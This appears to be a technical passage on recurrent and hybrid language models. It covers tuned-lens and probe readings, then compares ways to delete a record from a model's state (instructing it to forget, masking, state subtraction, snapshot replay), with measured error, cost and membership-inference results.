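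Paulo and colleagues also used the tuned lens to read the residual stream. It worked on Mamba and RWKV much as it does on transformers, with predictions that improved from layer to layer. In Mamba's earliest layers it returned the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.

For the other test, they trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice and used them to identify the correct answers to hard questions with Bob. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC over eleven tasks ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and from 0.66 to 0.75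 for BTLM, depending on the type of probe. Results varied greatly between tasks, and one type of probe scored 0.97 on one task but no better than guessing on two others. The probes could therefore often identify the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one, but they did not read the recurrent state.

### The state without the item

Deleting an item is harder than adding a direction, because the edit has to remove one thing and leave everything else unchanged. Ramesh gives the example of a doctor who tells an assistant that a patient may have pneumonia and then discusses the patient's symptoms. Tests rule out pneumonia, so the doctor asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis but not the rest of the discussion.

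Success needs a definition, because an assistant that replies "I don't remember" may still be using the diagnosis. Ramesh compares the edited state with the never-stored state, the one the model would have if it had processed the same conversation without the statement about pneumonia. The later messages stay exactly as they were. He tests four ways to respond to the request:

- tell the model to forget the record;
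- mask the record, which hides its entries in the KV cache from the attention layers;
- subtract a saved difference from the recurrent state;
- restore a snapshot from before the record and replay the later messages.

The third method runs the model twice, once with the record and once without, and saves the difference between the two states right after the record. When a deletion request arrives, the program works out what this difference has become since then and subtracts it from the current state.

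### When subtraction works

All the modern updates in this reference have the form

Sₜ = Aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ

where Aₜ decays or corrects the old state and Wₜ is the new write. Let a plus sign mark the run with the record and a minus sign the run without it. The difference between their states is dₜ = Sₜ⁺ − Sₜ⁻. Subtracting one update from the other gives

dₜ = Aₜ⁺ Sₜ₋₁⁺ − Aₜ⁻ Sₜ₋₁⁻ + Wₜ⁺ − Wₜ⁻

Adding and subtracting Aₜ⁺ Sₜ₋₁⁻ splits this into two parts:

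dₜ = Aₜ⁺ dₜ₋₁ + Fₜ,  where Fₜ = (Aₜ⁺ − Aₜ⁻) Sₜ₋₁⁻ + (Wₜ⁺ − Wₜ⁻)

The first part is the old difference carried forward by one token. The second part, Fₜ, is a new difference, which arises because the record changed how the model processed the current token. If the record ends at token r and the conversation at token T, applying the rule repeatedly gives

d_T = (A_T⁺ ⋯ A_{r+1}⁺) d_r + Σₛ (A_T⁺ ⋯ A_{s+1}⁺) Fₛ

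where s runs over the tokens after the record. The program can compute the first term from the saved difference d_r and the updates of the run with the record. Subtracting this term leaves the never-stored state plus the sum. The method therefore works exactly if, and only if, the later differences add up to zero once the model has carried them to the end.

In Ramesh's simplest example, the state is a single number. Right after the record, it is 2 in the run with the record and 1 in the run without it, so the saved difference is 1. The next token adds 1 to the state in the run with the record and 0 in the other, so the final states are 3 and 1. Subtracting the saved difference from 3 leaves 2, but the state would be 1 if the record had never been stored. If another token then added −1 only in the run with the record, the final states would be 2 and 1, and subtraction would give the right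 result because the two later differences cancel out.

The later tokens are the same in both runs, but the record changes what the lower layers pass on to the higher ones. For the same reason, the rule in the section on saving states for combining the states of two text chunks is only approximate. In some of Ramesh's tests, though, the first recurrent layer received identical inputs in both runs, and subtraction in that layer produced the state it would have had if the record had never been stored.

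### Carrying the difference forward

How hard it is to compute the first term depends on the update rule. With plain addition, the saved difference never changes. With decay, one only has to multiply each row by its accumulated decay. The delta rule also mixes the rows.

Suppose the saved difference is (1, 0), the gate is 1/2, the write strength is 1/2 and the key is (1, 1)/√2. The gate reduces the difference to (1/2, 0). The correction then removes half of the part that lies along the key, which is (1/8, 1/8). The result is

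(3/8, −1/8)

The second number went from zero to negative, which decay could not have caused. A program that tracks only the decay would subtract (1/2, 0) instead.

Ramesh measured the effect of such errors in Kimi Linear. Right after a record, the states with and without it differed by 30.8% of the size of the never-stored state. After 4,096 more tokens, the difference had shrunk to 4.5%. The table shows what each version of the subtraction left at that point, as a median over 24 synthetic test cases and 20 recurrent layers:

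| Correction | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Saved difference, unchanged | 27.5% |
| Saved difference, with decay only | 6.0% |
| Saved difference, fully carried forward | 4.4% |

Subtracting the unchanged difference did much more harm than doing nothing, because most of the original difference had faded by then. Even the full calculation barely helped. The arithmetic was correct, since the method was accurate to within a few millionths when Ramesh used the same later updates in both runs. But with the real updates, the values the model wrote after the record typically differed by about 25% between the runs, and the subtraction does not account for this.

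Replaying only part of the conversation doesn't help much either. When Ramesh replayed the first half of the later text exactly and carried the difference forward through the rest, 56% of the original difference remained.

The full calculation also takes a lot of storage and time. It needs every token's key, gates and write strength, which take up 481 KiB per token in Kimi Linear. After about 88 tokens, they take up more space than a snapshot of the recurrent and convolution states. In Ramesh's program, carrying the difference forward took 9.4 milliseconds per token, about seven times as long as having the model process the token again.

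### What an attacker could still learn

Ramesh compared the methods on 40 invented contexts about topics such as shipping, warehouses and laboratories. Each context contained a record with a code to delete, three records to keep, and 128 or 1,024 tokens of later text. After each edit, he asked the model for the deleted code.

He also simulated an attacker who already suspects a particular code and can see the model's probabilities, but not its state. The attacker looks up the probability of that code under three fixed questions and flags the context if the average score is above a threshold. Ramesh set the threshold using 40 other contexts. In the table, the AUC measures how well the attacker's score separates the edited runs from runs that never contained the record. The last column compares the probability of the code with its probability in the never-stored run, as a geometric average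 per token:

| Method | Code given, out of 40 | AUC | Contexts flagged | Probability of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 | 1.000 | 100% | 25.5 times |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 1.000 | 100% | 22.7 times |
| Subtraction | 40 | 1.000 | 100% | 24.2 times |
| Masking | 0 | 0.740 | 30% | 1.6 times |
| Masking and subtraction | 0 | 0.519 | 7.5% | 1.02 times |
| Replay | 0 | 0.500 | 7.5% | 1 |
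| Never stored | 0 | 0.500 | 7.5% | 1 |

The instruction to forget had little effect beyond making the model withhold the code in 7 of 40 contexts. Subtraction alone did not affect the answers because the attention layers could still look up the code in the KV cache. In another text, Ramesh set all the recurrent matrices to zero, and the model still gave the first token of a deleted code a probability of 88%. This fits the evidence in the previous section that attention retrieves exact details in hybrid models.

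After masking, the attacker still flagged 12 of the 40 contexts, compared with 3 of 40 that had never contained the record. With so few contexts, the 30% rate is very uncertain (Ramesh gives a 95% interval of 5% to 50%). The attack also cannot recover an unknown code. It would be easier to use against a diagnosis, because there are only a few likely illnesses to try.

Adding subtraction to masking removed nearly all of this signal. Since subtraction changes only the recurrent matrices, most of what the attacker detected after masking must have depended on them. Subtraction alone still left the matrices about 70% as far from the never-stored state as they were without correction. Most of the remaining difference apparently had little to do with the code, and may reflect how the record changed the processing of the later text, which these questions did not test. As in Villani's transfers between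 models, numerical distance was a poor guide to the model's predictions.

Subtraction alone had a stronger effect in models without attention, but it overcorrected. With the record present, Mamba-2 gave the secret about 1.7 times as much probability per token as when the record had never been stored. After the subtraction, the probability was about 20% lower than in the never-stored run, so an attacker could in principle notice that the secret was suspiciously improbable. RWKV-7 behaved similarly. Ramesh left the buffers of recent inputs unchanged in both models, so the matrices may not be the only cause.

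A correct answer after a deletion doesn't necessarily mean the deletion failed. In one test with facts about a fictional author, Kimi Linear gave the same answer about the author's gender after masking, after replay and when it had never received the record, so it could evidently guess the answer.

### Replay and its cost

Replay restores the complete session state from before the record and then processes the later messages again. Ramesh compared the result with a run from scratch without the record, in the 40 test contexts and the 40 used to set the threshold. In all 80, the recurrent states, convolution states, active KV caches and logits matched exactly. They also matched exactly in 64 tests on Qwen3.5-4B.

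Replay should match the original run in theory, because it performs the same computation from the same starting point. The tests show that the software had saved everything it needed and that rounding did not make the results differ. The match required both runs to process the text in the same chunks.

Wang and Wang's replay saves compute by rerunning only the recurrence from recorded inputs, but it would not work for deletion. The model computed those inputs while it still had the record, so the record influenced them. Deleting the record requires rerunning the whole model on the later text.

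The time this takes depends on how far back the record is. Ramesh measured it for nine records in a context with 128 records. The newest record had no later text to replay. The oldest took 6.70 seconds, almost as long as rebuilding the whole state in 6.77 seconds. The average was 3.49 seconds. These times depend on having a snapshot right before each record, which takes storage:

| Snapshots saved | Storage | Average replay time |
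|---|---|---|
| Before every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
| Every 16th | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s (estimated) |
| Every 32nd | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 s (estimated) |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s (estimated) |

Saving every 16th snapshot cuts storage by a factor of about 14 and adds only 0.4 seconds. The figures cover the recurrent and convolution states, at 41.4 MiB per snapshot. The service must also keep the text of the conversation to replay it, and delete any snapshots taken after the record, since the record influenced them too.

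Replay can also correct information the model has already read. In one invented conversation, the model had read that a patient's mother had breast cancer. Masking this statement made the model say the patient had not mentioned her mother's health. Replacing the statement and replaying the next 55 tokens took 0.16 seconds, and the model then answered "Benign breast lump". The same procedure worked in all 12 contexts of a separate test. The other methods could at best remove the old answer, because they don't give the model the new one.

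Replay cannot remove a copy of the item in a later message. If the assistant had summarised the case and mentioned pneumonia, the replayed conversation would still include that summary, and so would the conversation that defines the never-stored state. Removing it would require regenerating the assistant's later responses without the diagnosis, and the user's messages might no longer fit the new responses. Ramesh did not test this.
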